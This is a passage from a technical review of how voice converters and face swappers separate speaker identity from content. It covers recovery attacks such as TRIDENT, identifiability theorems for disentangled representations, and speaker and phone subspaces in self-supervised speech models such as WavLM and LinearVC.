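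### Is accent part of the speaker or part of the content?

Quamer and colleagues compared the codes inside TVTSyn before and after its bottleneck. They averaged each recording's codes over time and plotted the averages in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps close neighbours close. Before the bottleneck, each speaker's recordings formed a tight cluster, and the clusters fell into two large groups, native and non-native speakers of English. After the bottleneck, the speakers' clusters were much looser, but the two groups were still separate.

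The plots are only suggestive, because a loose cluster can still contain enough information to identify a speaker. t-SNE is also nonlinear, so it can't show whether speakers differ along fixed directions. Voice conversion by linear maps tests this more directly.

Quamer and colleagues don't regard the remaining gap as a failure. A non-native speaker may replace one English sound with another or stress syllables differently, and a code that records the sounds accurately has to record these differences too. By that reasoning, accent is content, but it can also reveal who is speaking. If Anna is the only Spanish speaker in an office in Glasgow, her accent is enough to identify her.

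Some systems do remove accent while keeping the words. Bakari and colleagues ran a classifier for 13 English accents on speech before and after anonymization. It was right 57% of the time on the original recordings and 28% after a system based on an audio codec, a network that compresses sound. After a system with vector quantization, it was right 7.7% of the time, no better than guessing. With that system, the classifier still recognized 56% of the Canadian recordings but none from eight of the other accents, so it probably labeled much of the output as North American speech. A different classifier, trained on the anonymized speech, might have detected more of the accent.

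### Equal error rates

To test whether a converted recording still identifies its original speaker, researchers usually use a speaker verifier, a network that scores how similar two voices are. The verifier accepts two recordings as the same speaker if their score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. An EER of 5% means that, at this threshold, the verifier accepts 5% of different-speaker pairs and rejects 5% of same-speaker pairs. An EER of 50% means that it does no better than chance.

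The meaning of an EER depends on which pairs of recordings the verifier compares. In a recovery test, the verifier compares Anna's converted speech with real recordings of Anna and of other people, so a low EER means that her identity has leaked. In a conversion test, it tries to distinguish real recordings of Ben from speech converted into his voice, so a high EER means that the new voice is convincing. A converter's developer wants a high EER in both tests.

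The EER also depends on the verifier. Bakari and colleagues tested the codec-based anonymizer with a verifier that relies mainly on timbre, the quality of sound that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch, and got an EER of 49.5%. The EER was 32.0% with a verifier designed to pick up other cues, such as rhythm, accent and speaking style.

The verifier's training matters even more. By the usual measures, TVTSyn's conversions are, on average, no more similar to the original speaker than two different people are to each other, and as similar to the new speaker as two real recordings of one person. When Quamer and colleagues used TVTSyn to anonymize speech, a verifier trained on ordinary recordings had an EER of 47.6%. Retraining the verifier on anonymized speech, with TVTSyn unchanged, lowered the EER to 14.6%.

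Retraining the verifier does not always work so well. In the same comparison, the best entry in a 2024 anonymization contest still had an EER of 48.3% against a retrained verifier. Unlike TVTSyn, that system did not have to work live.

### TRIDENT

Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran the most extensive recovery test, published in July 2026 as *Expose Your Disguise*. They converted recordings of 9,583 people with seven voice converters and trained the network in their system, TRIDENT, to produce an embedding of the original speaker. During training, one extra branch of the network learns to recognize which converter made the recording, and another learns to identify the new speaker. The loss pushes the original speaker's embedding away from the new speaker's.

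TRIDENT was tested on 40 people who were not in the training data, with three real recordings of each person for reference. Each person's speech was converted into the voices of the other 39, twenty times each, and every result was compared with the reference recordings to find whose were closest. The table compares TRIDENT with ECAPA, a standard speaker recognizer trained on ordinary speech.

| Converter | ECAPA names the original speaker | ECAPA EER | TRIDENT names the original speaker | TRIDENT EER |
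|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGAIN-VC | 10.9% | 31.2% | 97.8% | 1.3% |
| VQVC | 4.8% | 40.8% | 83.4% | 6.8% |
| VQVC+ | 11.2% | 36.7% | 94.4% | 3.9% |
| BNE-Seq2seqMoL | 1.7% | 46.2% | 77.4% | 7.9% |
| FreeVC | 6.3% | 40.0% | 93.7% | 3.9% |
| Diff-HierVC | 9.5% | 32.6% | 95.4% | 2.6% |
| DDDM-VC | 6.5% | 35.1% | 95.0% | 3.0% |
| Average | 7.3% | 37.5% | 91.0% | 4.2% |
| No conversion | 83.8% | 4.2% | 98.5% | 1.1% |

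TRIDENT identifies people from converted speech more often than ECAPA does from real speech. Most of its accuracy comes from the training data rather than its two special branches, since it still identified the right person in about 85% of cases without either branch.

ECAPA's low accuracy does not prove that these converters remove almost all trace of the original speaker, because a test can miss information that is present, as the linear probe did with z = e + 0.001p. The accuracy is also misleading because the new voice always belonged to someone else on the list of 40, so a recognizer that matched the converted speech to the new voice would tend to select that person. ECAPA's EERs are a fairer measure, and they are all below 50%, so even ECAPA detected some trace of the original speakers.

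TRIDENT was less accurate when there were more speakers to choose from. With four of the converters, it identified the right speaker in 95% of cases among 40 speakers and 82% among 100. With 231 speakers, it was right in 70% of cases. Playing the converted speech over a real mobile phone call reduced average accuracy for the original 40 speakers from 91% to 79%.

A fraudster might also use a converter that investigators have never seen. To simulate this, Zhang and colleagues trained TRIDENT on five converters and tested it on four others. It identified the right speaker in 62% of cases for AdaIN-VC, 72% for StarGANv2-VC, 76% for DDDM-VC and 77% for VQVC+. For DDDM-VC and VQVC+, accuracy was about 95% when TRIDENT had trained on those converters. Some of what TRIDENT learns is evidently specific to the converters it trained on, but most of its ability transfers to new ones.

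Cao and colleagues disguised the voices in PseudoVC's training data with converters based on FreeVC, but TRIDENT recovers the original speaker from 94% of FreeVC's conversions. PseudoVC's content encoder therefore very likely still received recordings that identified the speaker, much as traces of the original face can remain in DreamID's training pictures.

### What does the recovery network pick up?

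A developer could reply that TRIDENT doesn't prove these converters fail, because it may recognize Anna by her rhythm or accent, which they weren't designed to remove. Bargum and colleagues note that most converters change only the aspects of sound that make up timbre, not rhythm, stress or intonation. A converter that copies Anna's rhythm into Ben's voice is therefore working as intended.

Some evidence supports this reply. The 40 test speakers were reading audiobooks, where Mehlman and colleagues found rhythm especially revealing. Zhang and colleagues also converted recordings twice with the same converter, first to a random voice and then to the final one. TRIDENT was still right in 89% of cases, compared with 95% after a single conversion by the same five converters. If each conversion removed most of a faint trace of Anna's timbre, two should leave very little, whereas a rhythm that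 the converter copies faithfully would survive any number of conversions.

But rhythm is unlikely to explain everything. VQVC+ adds skip connections to VQVC, which carry fine detail past the quantized code. TRIDENT recovers the speaker from 94% of VQVC+ conversions but only 83% of VQVC conversions. If TRIDENT relied on rhythm alone, skip connections should make little difference, unless VQVC's coarser sound also blurs the rhythm. In the test with 231 speakers, only 73 were audiobook readers, and the rest came from celebrity interviews. If all speakers counted equally, TRIDENT must have identified the celebrities correctly at least 56% of the time, even if it made no mistakes with the readers. Rhythm alone identified very few of the celebrities in Mehlman and colleagues' test, though that test probably had many more people to choose from.

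A less obvious possibility is the recording itself. Two clips from one interview share a microphone and a room, and a converter may pass on traces of both. Wellington, Liu and Yamagishi (2025), in *Quantifying Source Speaker Leakage in One-to-One Voice Conversion*, found some evidence of this. They converted the speech of one person into the voice of another and used the converter's own speaker encoder to measure three sets of similarities:

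- B, between the original speaker and the new speaker
- R, between the converted speech and the original speaker
- G, between the converted speech and the new speaker

If nothing leaks, the converted speech should be no more like the original speaker than the new speaker is, so R should look like B. If a great deal leaks, R should look like G. They compared the distributions with the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one histogram into another, and defined leakage as

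L = EMD(B, G)/EMD(R, G).

L is 1 when R is the same as B, and it grows as R approaches G.

In recordings made for testing consumer devices, L was 1.1 when the two speakers matched in sex, age group, accent and recording environment. It rose to between 1.7 and 2.1 when only the environment differed, for example when one speaker was recorded in a car and the other in an office. When the target voice was from southern England, L was 3.0 for a Scottish speaker and 0.8 for a speaker from the Midlands. It was 6.5 when a woman's speech was converted to a man's voice.

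I wouldn't put much weight on the exact values. Each comes from one pair of speakers, whom Wellington and colleagues chose from groups as small as two. All the conversions also used the same vocoder, the network that produces the final sound. In a second collection, made under good recording conditions, changing a woman's voice to a man's gave an L of only 1.2. But if the environment does leak, some of what TRIDENT recovers may not be voice, rhythm or accent.

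Any leak, whatever its source, counts against the claim that no information is left over. These converters synthesize the whole recording, so they don't paste back any of the original audio, as a face swapper does with the original hair. Whatever identifies Anna must have passed through the converter, though it may have bypassed the content code through a skip connection or a separate pitch signal. To measure how much of that information comes from her voice, an experimenter could give every recording the same timing and pitch contour before conversion, use reference recordings from a different room, and retrain the recovery network on the results.

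## When separation can be guaranteed: identifiability

An attack like TRIDENT can prove that identity has leaked into a code, but a failed attack can't prove that the code contains no identity information. Identifiability theorems can prove this if their assumptions hold. A model is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine the underlying factors, up to a stated ambiguity such as their order or scale.

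### The impossibility theorem

The best-known result is that no method can separate the factors behind arbitrary data using unlabelled examples alone, which Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

The simplest case has two factors. Let c be how wide a mouth is open and s how wide the jaw is, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose they are independent and Gaussian, and a generator G draws the face G(c, s). Now rotate the two factors by 45 degrees:

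u = (c + s)/√2, v = (c − s)/√2

Both u and v have a mean of 0 and a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. The pair (u, v) therefore has the same distribution as (c, s). A second generator could take u and v, undo the rotation and draw the face with G. It would produce the same faces with the same probabilities, so no one could tell from any amount of data whether the "real" factors are c and s or u and v.

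The difference matters when swapping faces. Suppose Anna has c = 1 and s = 1, and Ben has c = −1 and s = 1. A swapper that uses u as the content code and v as the identity code takes u = √2 from Anna and v = −√2 from Ben, which gives c = 0 and s = 2. The resulting face has a half-closed mouth and a wider jaw than Anna or Ben, even though their jaws are equally wide. A discriminator can't detect this either, because over many random pairs of faces, the swaps have the same distribution as real faces.

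Locatello and colleagues extend the argument to any two or more independent factors with a probability density. Their proof builds the confusing alternative in steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the resulting Gaussian factors with a matrix that has no zero entries, so that every new factor depends on every old one.
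4. Undo the second step and then the first, which returns the new factors to the original scales.

Every step is reversible, and the new factors have the same distribution as the old ones. Infinitely many rotations work, so there are infinitely many alternative sets of factors. As *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains, a representation that separates the factors of one model must mix those of the other.

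Locatello and colleagues also tested how much this matters in practice. They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, which add noise to the code and push its numbers towards independent Gaussians. They combined six training objectives, six strengths of the extra pressure towards separation and seven sets of simple images, and trained each combination with 50 random seeds, which fix random choices such as the network's initial weights.

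On average, the choice of objective explained only 37% of the variance in the separation scores. Objective and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. The seed mattered enough that a run with a bad setting could score higher than a run with a good one.

Without labels, there was also no reliable way to find the good runs. Scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, were of little use. Settings that did well with one random seed matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time when tried with another seed on the same images and the same separation score. The figure fell to 59.3% on different images, and to 54.9% when the separation score was different too, while chance would give about 50%.

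### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem by Locatello and colleagues rules out a guarantee of separation without assumptions about the data or the network. They don't conclude that separation is impossible in practice. The theorem covers arbitrary generators, but real faces and voices may have structure that a network can exploit, and a network's architecture may make it favour the unmixed factors. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that use labels or matched pairs.

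*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) guarantees separation without labels by restricting the generator. Suppose we change one factor slightly and record the change in every pixel as a vector. The vectors for different factors must be at right angles, whatever the factors' values. If the factors are also independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, the data determine the factors up to order and scale.

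The rotation example shows why they allow only one Gaussian factor. If an image consists of two pixels with the values c and s, then u and v change it in directions at right angles, just as c and s do. With two uniform factors, the possible values of c and s fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond, a difference that would be visible in the data. The procedure in Locatello's proof turns the diamond back into a square, but the resulting factors no longer change the image in directions at right angles.

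Simon and colleagues also prove a version for dependent factors. Instead of independence, it requires every combination of factor values to be possible, along with some technical conditions. Their example is a ball on a rectangular field. Changing its coordinates along the two sides moves it in directions at right angles to each other, and so does changing its distance and direction from the centre. But distance and direction fail the new condition, because the largest distances are possible only towards the corners.

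They trained 720 invertible networks on artificial data that met their assumptions. Networks without the right-angle constraint fitted the data well but consistently failed to recover the factors, while networks with it often recovered them almost perfectly. A second experiment used a variational autoencoder, which adds independent noise to each number in the code and so tends to produce right angles. Replacing this noise with a more flexible kind reduced a standard separation score from 0.53 to 0.18 on one set of images and from 0.19 to 0.10 on another.

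Simon and colleagues say their findings challenge the prevailing impossibility claims. The findings do challenge the broad claim that separation always needs supervision, but they are consistent with Locatello's theorem, which allows for assumptions about the generator. It is also doubtful that faces meet the assumption used here, that different factors change the pixels at right angles to each other. Opening the mouth and widening the jaw both move the edge of the chin, so there is no obvious reason for their pixel changes to be at right angles. Simon and colleagues answer that acting at right angles is part of what makes something a factor. On that definition, the recovered factors may not be the ones a face swapper needs.

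Other recent results restrict the generator differently. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, give several conditions on how factors act on the data, some of them based on sparsity, meaning that each factor affects only a few observed variables. Each condition is enough to identify groups of factors without any assumption about the factors' statistics. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee, that the factors shared by two groups of observed variables can be separated from those that affect only one group.

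### Pairs that share content

Matched pairs offer a way round the impossibility theorem without restricting the generator so much. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, consider pairs

x = f(c, s) and x̃ = f(c, s̃),

in which the content c is the same and the style s may change. For a face swapper, these could be two people with the same expression, so that "style" means identity. They assume that:

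- The generator f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so a picture determines its content and style.
- All combinations of content and style values can occur.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing within a pair. When it changes, it can at least move to any nearby value.
- The number of content variables, n, is known.

Content and style don't have to be independent. Style can even depend causally on content.

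The version of their theorem closest to common practice trains an encoder g that outputs n numbers between 0 and 1. It minimizes

average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term makes the two codes in a pair agree. H is the entropy, which is largest when the codes are spread evenly over all possible values, so including it prevents the encoder from giving every picture the same code. The proof has three steps.

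1. Some encoder achieves the best possible value of both terms. It extracts the true content and rescales it so that the codes are evenly spread. Any other encoder with the lowest loss must therefore also give both pictures in a pair the same code and spread its codes evenly.
2. Suppose that the code of such an encoder still depends on some style variable, at least for some pictures. Because everything is smooth, it must also depend on that variable for all sufficiently similar pictures. Some pairs will fall among these pictures and differ in that variable, so their codes will differ, which contradicts the first step. The code is therefore a function of content alone, h(c).
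3. The function h turns the n content variables into n evenly spread numbers. By an earlier result about smooth maps, it can do this only if it never gives two different contents the same code. So h is invertible, and the code keeps all of the content.

The researchers call this block-identifiability because it recovers the content variables as a group. Block-identifiability rules out a code that swaps open and shut mouths between one person and another, an error that self-reconstruction, cycle consistency and discriminators all fail to detect. If Anna and Ben appear in pairs with the same expression, Anna's open mouth must get the same code as Ben's.

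The theorem also excludes the earlier code z = e + 0.001p, but only narrowly. When Anna and Ben have the same expression, their codes differ by 0.001, which adds a millionth to the first term. The theorem describes an encoder with exactly the lowest loss, and a real training run could easily stop a millionth above that minimum, with the person still perfectly readable from the code.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the code contains no information about style. In an experiment with five content and five style variables, the code predicted the content almost perfectly, but it also explained about 7% of the variance in style when content and style were independent, and 80% when style depended on content. Much of that 80% is unavoidable, because the content itself then predicts the style. The rest comes from spare capacity. Correlated content variables need less room than the code's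 n numbers provide, and the encoder fills the remainder with style, as AutoVC does when its bottleneck is too wide.

Block recovery guarantees even less about directions, because the theorem allows any invertible h. Suppose the content consists of mouth opening and head angle, and their codes fill a square evenly. Suppose also that h rotates the codes inside a circle within the square, turning those near the centre further than those near the edge. This rotation preserves area, so the codes remain evenly spread. Both pictures in a pair also still share a code, so the loss is exactly the same. But a face that gradually opens its mouth now follows a curve through the square, so no single vector opens the mouth from every starting point.

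In another version of the theorem, the encoder is invertible and only the first n numbers of its output have to agree within a pair. Those numbers contain only content, but the rest can mix style with content, so this version doesn't guarantee separate subspaces either.

Identifying individual factors within a block requires a further assumption. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) first separates the wanted variables from the rest as a block, then uses sparsity to rule out mixtures within the block. This identifies each factor but does not show that equal changes in a factor correspond to equal changes in the code.

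Training can still produce a nearly linear code. In the hardest version of von Kügelgen's experiment, a linear regression explained 98% of the variance in content. The theorem doesn't predict this result, which comes from one kind of artificial data and one kind of network.

### Differential independence

Matched pairs are rare in face swapping and voice conversion. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) requires only several collections of unpaired examples, called domains. Content has the same distribution in every domain, while the distribution of style differs. In the paper's animal photographs, for example, the domains are cats, dogs and wild animals, the content is the pose and the style is the breed.

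Earlier theorems of this kind assumed that content and style were statistically independent, or that they affected separate parts of the data. Timilsina and colleagues replace these assumptions with differential independence, which requires any small change in content to alter the picture in a direction perpendicular to the effect of any small change in style. This is Simon and colleagues' condition applied to two blocks instead of individual factors. Style may still depend on content. For example, certain breeds could appear more often in certain poses, as long as changing the pose and changing the breed alter the pixels in perpendicular directions.

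They also assume "domain variability". If a set of content–style combinations occurs in every domain and isn't defined by content alone, its probability must differ between at least two domains. Under these assumptions, a generator that reproduces the data in every domain and keeps the two kinds of change at right angles recovers content and style, each up to an invertible map. This result improves on von Kügelgen's theorem by also recovering style, but it has the same limitation, because an invertible map can bend any straight line.

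Only the recovery of style depends on the right angles. If they are slightly off, the theorem still guarantees recovery of the content, but traces of content can enter the style code. Timilsina and colleagues bound these traces, and the bound grows with the error in the angle.

Their experiments are consistent with this. Without the right-angle constraint, a generator trained on the animal photographs turned a tiger into a leopard when only the pose should have changed, whereas with the constraint the animal stayed the same. When translating between kinds of animal, the full system had an FID of 7.1, compared with 10.5 for a similar system that assumes independence. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. However, these experiments evaluated the images rather than the codes.

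### What each application supplies

Face swappers, style-transfer systems and voice converters all use some information beyond unlabelled examples, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But that information may still not be enough for any of the positive results to apply.

| Extra information | Systems that use it | Closest theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of the person or domain | Original deepfakes, MUNIT | Timilsina and colleagues |
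| A pretrained recognizer | FaceShifter, SimSwap, AutoVC, Gatys's style transfer | Reizinger and colleagues |
| A capacity limit | AutoVC, TVTSyn | Wang and colleagues |
| Altered copies | MYSTIQUE, DreamID, PseudoVC, SCAdapter | von Kügelgen and colleagues, Wang and colleagues |

**Labels.** The original deepfake program is trained on pictures labelled as Anna or Ben, so each person is a domain and identity is the style. Timilsina's theorem requires both people to have the same distribution of expressions, poses and lighting. Ordinary footage rarely meets this condition, as with the volunteer who squinted outdoors.

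Domain variability is a bigger problem. If Anna and Ben each have an open mouth half the time, the assumption fails for the set of faces that show either Anna with her mouth open or Ben with his mouth shut, because this set has a probability of one half in both domains. Adding more people doesn't help, because one can choose a different half of the expressions for each person. The right-angle condition doesn't help either, since reversing the scale of mouth opening for Ben alone leaves every right angle intact.

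So the theorem does not explain why deepfakes seldom exchange open and shut mouths. A likelier explanation is that a shared encoder tends to detect an open mouth in the same way on Anna's face and on Ben's. This tendency is an architectural bias of the kind Locatello and colleagues say researchers should state openly.

**A pretrained recognizer.** Only this case has a theorem about linearity. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) studies networks trained with the ordinary classification loss. It assumes that each example's true factors form a point on a sphere, and that the examples of each class scatter evenly around a centre. If there are enough classes and they are spread widely enough, the best possible classifier's code is a linear function of the true factors.

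ArcFace also has a reference vector for each person, but the theorem doesn't cover the margin in its loss, and photographs of a person may not be scattered evenly around any central point. In Reizinger and colleagues' simulations, a linear map explained 99.8% of the variance in the true factors under favourable conditions, but only 65.5% when the examples of each class were much more tightly bunched.

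Even if the assumptions held, the result would be a problem for face swapping, because the code would be linear in all the factors, including those that vary between photographs of one person. Reizinger and colleagues trained a network to name the shape of an object in simple 3D scenes. A linear probe could then predict the object's size from the network's code, with a correlation of 0.99 between predicted and true sizes, compared with 0.21 for a probe on the raw pixels. By the same reasoning, a face recognizer's code could contain pose and lighting along with identity. The result also wouldn't guarantee that a face could be edited by adding a fixed vector to its code, because this usually moves the code off the surface where the codes of real examples lie.

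*Can Diffusion Models Disentangle?* (Wang, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for a setting close to AutoVC's, where the model is given the speaker's identity and the content is independent of the speaker. If training limits the code's capacity by penalizing any information beyond the amount in the true content, and some smoothness conditions hold, the best code contains almost no information about the speaker.

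Nobody knows the right limit for real speech, and the independence of content and speaker is doubtful because accent and rhythm connect the two. A speaker code computed from a recording may also vary with the words spoken. In *Discrete Unit based Masking for Improving Disentanglement in Voice Conversion*, Lee, Ulgen and Sisman (2024) found that hiding some of the speech sounds from the speaker encoder made one converter's output 44% more intelligible, in relative terms.

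Meeting all the conditions would still not make conversion reliable. For example, the code that exchanges open and shut mouths contains exactly one bit, the same as the true content, and reveals nothing about the person. Wang and colleagues recognize this problem and note that AutoVC's developers seem to have overlooked it. They suggest that speech and images may have structure that makes such methods work anyway.

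They also describe a special case that avoids this problem. If a recording is the sum of a content part and a speaker part, and the two parts lie in orthogonal subspaces that together span the whole space, the content can't be distorted in this way. But the special case assumes the third of the four claims, about separate subspaces, instead of proving it.

Wang and colleagues show that altered copies can fix the capacity-limit approach. The encoder receives a copy with the same content in another style, and the system has to reconstruct the original. The copy's style must carry almost no information about the original's style beyond what the content already reveals. Otherwise, training encourages the encoder to pass on any remaining traces of the original's style.

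PseudoVC and MYSTIQUE's face randomization both work this way, and both appear to break the condition, because their altered voices and faces still carry traces of the originals.

Von Kügelgen's theorem is less strict about such traces. A style variable only has to change slightly, and only some of the time, because the loss directly penalizes any difference between the two codes. DeID-VC includes such a penalty, as does ContentVec, a speech encoder that, according to *Speaker Disentanglement of Speech Pre-trained Model Based on Interpretability* (2025), learns from copies with altered voices.

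The theorem's guarantee doesn't hold if part of the style never changes, because the theorem defines whatever stays the same as content. If a voice converter copies Anna's rhythm into every altered recording, her rhythm counts as content. InSwapper likewise made the ears and neck content by copying them into the altered pictures used to train MYSTIQUE.

Alterations can also damage the content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested common alterations on rendered images of seven kinds of object. The alterations left the kind of object unchanged, so it should have been part of the content. But with small random crops alone, a linear classifier could identify the kind of object from the code only 14% of the time, which is chance, while the background colour could be recovered almost perfectly. Combining small crops with colour distortion raised the accuracy to 100%. Neither alteration was enough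 by itself, and the theorem can't be used to predict which combination will work.

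## Offsets, rotations and subspaces in speech models

Face swappers, style-transfer systems and voice converters are designed to separate identity from content. Researchers have also examined the internals of some speech models that were not designed for this, to see whether they separate voices from words anyway. These models are self-supervised, meaning they train on recordings without labels. CPC (contrastive predictive coding) learns to pick the true continuation of a recording from a set of decoys, and APC (autoregressive predictive coding) predicts the continuation itself. HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM learn to fill in hidden stretches of speech, and WavLM is trained to do this even when noise or a second voice overlaps the recording. Each model turns every frame, a slice of 10 or 20 milliseconds, into a code of 256 to 1,024 numbers.

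### Speaker directions and phone directions

Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, ran a CPC model with 512-number codes on eight minutes of reading from each of 40 people. They averaged the codes for each speaker, which gave 40 points, and for each phone (a single speech sound, such as the vowel in "cat"), which gave 39. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which points vary most, to each set of points to get a list of speaker directions and a list of phone directions.

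The similarity between a speaker direction and a phone direction is scored from 0, when they are at right angles, to 1, when they are parallel. For each of the top 20 speaker directions, the most similar phone direction scored 0.13 on average and never more than 0.26. An average this low is unsurprising, because the best of 39 random directions in 512 dimensions would score about 0.11.

The codes of a real network don't spread evenly over all their dimensions, so random directions are too weak a baseline, and an untrained network is a better one. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the first two speaker and phone directions align strongly in a CPC model with random weights, so training evidently reduces this alignment.

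Speaker and phone directions partly overlap. When Liu and colleagues averaged the codes for each combination of speaker and phone, ten of the 13 main directions matched only phone directions, one matched only a speaker direction, and two matched both. Those two also distinguish men from women.

If speaker directions are at right angles to phone directions, removing the speaker directions by projection, as TRACE does with content directions, should leave phone information intact. Liu and colleagues removed all 40 speaker directions this way. The error of a linear probe identifying the speaker from a single frame rose from 0.45% to 82.3%, while the error of a phone probe rose only from 25.2% to 25.4%. The speaker probe was still right 17.7% of the time, about seven times the 2.5% expected from guessing among 40 people, although Liu and colleagues conclude that the method removes nearly all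 the speaker information. When they took the speaker directions from a different set of people, the probe was right 34% of the time.

Subtracting each speaker's average code from all of that speaker's frames was much simpler and did almost as well, raising the probe's error to 76.1%. *Analyzing Speaker Information in Self-Supervised Models to Improve Zero-Resource Speech Processing* (2021) had reported that the average code of a recording captures much of the information about the speaker. In CPC, then, most of what a linear probe uses to recognize Anna is an offset that is the same in every frame she speaks.

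The CPC models' decoys came from the same speaker as the true continuation, so the voice didn't help identify the right answer. This may have accidentally kept identity out of the directions that CPC uses for phones, but it makes it harder to explain why the codes contain identity at all, a question Liu and colleagues leave open. They saw a similar pattern in APC, which has no decoys, so same-speaker decoys are probably not essential for this separation.

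### Six models and their layers

Mohamed and colleagues extended the comparison to every layer of six trained models, including HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. They deleted the speaker directions one at a time, most important first, and measured how much of the variation between phone averages remained. Their measure of orthogonality, cumulative residual variance, is the area under the resulting curve. They chose this method because comparing directions in pairs gives the same weight to a direction that accounts for most of the differences between speakers as to one that accounts for hardly any.

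All the trained models scored high. An untrained HuBERT also scored fairly high in its last layers, though lower than the trained models, so some of the orthogonality may come from the architecture.

Phones were easier to recognize in layers where phones and speakers were more orthogonal, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 within each of the five transformer models. The isotropy of the phone averages, meaning how evenly they spread in all directions, was a stronger predictor. It correlated with phone recognition at 0.69 to 0.90 within the trained models. For recognizing sounds, spreading them out from one another may therefore matter more than keeping them at right angles to voices. However, these are correlations across layers, and both quantities could depend on something else that training changes. Orthogonality did not correlate significantly with how well a probe could recognize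 speakers within any single model.

### Neighbouring sounds in one frame

Speech models also use nearly orthogonal directions for information unrelated to speakers. In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied how a single frame can represent both the current phone and its neighbours. They computed a "voicing" vector by subtracting the average code of unvoiced consonants, such as p, from that of voiced ones, such as b. They then made a second voicing vector by sorting the same kind of frames according to whether the previous phone was voiced.

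Vectors for different positions were close to orthogonal, whereas related vectors for the same position were much more alike. If the vectors for two positions were the same, one could tell from a frame that a nearby phone was voiced, but not which one. This pattern of similarity held in every layer of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, for English and for recordings in 95 languages that the models had not seen in training. Vectors for positions further from the current phone were shorter. In WavLM's last layer, the frames switched from one set of directions to the next at the boundaries between phones.

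Choi and colleagues suggest, as a general principle, that such models keep different sources of information in separate subspaces. Their evidence comes from averages, as in the speaker studies. They also tested whether arithmetic works on the codes, for example whether b − d + t gives p. They used a lenient standard, counting an analogy as successful if the result was, on average, more similar to the right phone than different phones are to each other.

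### Voice conversion with one matrix

Conversion is a harder test than probing, because the altered codes have to produce the right sound. Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *LinearVC*, converted voices with a single matrix. They used the codes from the sixth layer of WavLM-Large, which have 1,024 numbers for each 20-millisecond frame. To turn Anna's voice into Ben's, LinearVC works as follows:

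1. Run 2.7 minutes of each person's speech through WavLM. Anna and Ben don't have to say the same words.
2. Pair each of Anna's frames with its nearest neighbour, the frame of Ben's whose code points in the most similar direction. Anna's codes form the rows of a matrix X, and their partners form the rows of Y.
3. Find the matrix W that minimizes ‖Y − XW‖², the sum of the squared differences.
4. Multiply each frame of a new recording of Anna by W, and pass the results to a vocoder that turns WavLM codes into sound.

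A speech recognizer got 4.9% of the words wrong on 7,800 conversions between 40 people, compared with 4.3% on the original recordings. LinearVC had an equal error rate (EER) of 33.6% and FreeVC had 10.5%, where a higher rate means better conversion. Listeners also found LinearVC's voices more similar to the new speakers, but rated FreeVC's as more natural.

Kamper and colleagues then restricted the map, using another 40 speakers. When the map is only a constant vector, LinearVC adds the same 1,024 numbers to every frame. When the map is an orthogonal matrix, LinearVC can rotate or reflect the codes around the origin but can't change the distances or angles between them.

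| Map from Anna to Ben | Adjustable numbers | Word error rate | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | 1,024 | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Rotation or reflection | 523,776 | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Rotation or reflection, plus constant vector | 524,800 | 5.0% | 28.3% |
| Any matrix | 1,048,576 | 5.4% | 31.8% |
| Any matrix, plus constant vector | 1,049,600 | 5.5% | 31.8% |

All five maps keep the words. Kamper and colleagues heard the voice change considerably with the constant vector, but it didn't sound much like the new speaker's. Rotation accounts for most of the remaining improvement.

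A rotation can imitate an offset. If all codes share a large average m, a rotation that turns m into m′ moves every frame by roughly m′ − m. The gain of only 0.6 points from adding an offset to a rotation may therefore understate what the offset contributes. The fairest measure of what rotation adds is the difference between the offset alone (7.7%) and the two together (28.3%).

### An example with two sounds

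A two-dimensional example shows why an offset can fail where a rotation succeeds. Suppose there are only two sounds. Anna's codes for them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Ben's codes are Anna's rotated by 90 degrees, or (0, 1) and (−1, 0).

Anna's average code is (0.5, 0.5) and Ben's is (−0.5, 0.5), so the best constant vector is the difference, (−1, 0). Adding it to Anna's codes gives:

| | Anna's code | After the offset | Ben's code | Distance |
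|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sound | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Second sound | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1 |

The offset matches Ben's average but misses each of his two sounds by 1. The rotation, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), matches both sounds exactly. No single offset could do this, because the first sound has to move by (−1, 1) and the second by (−1, −1).

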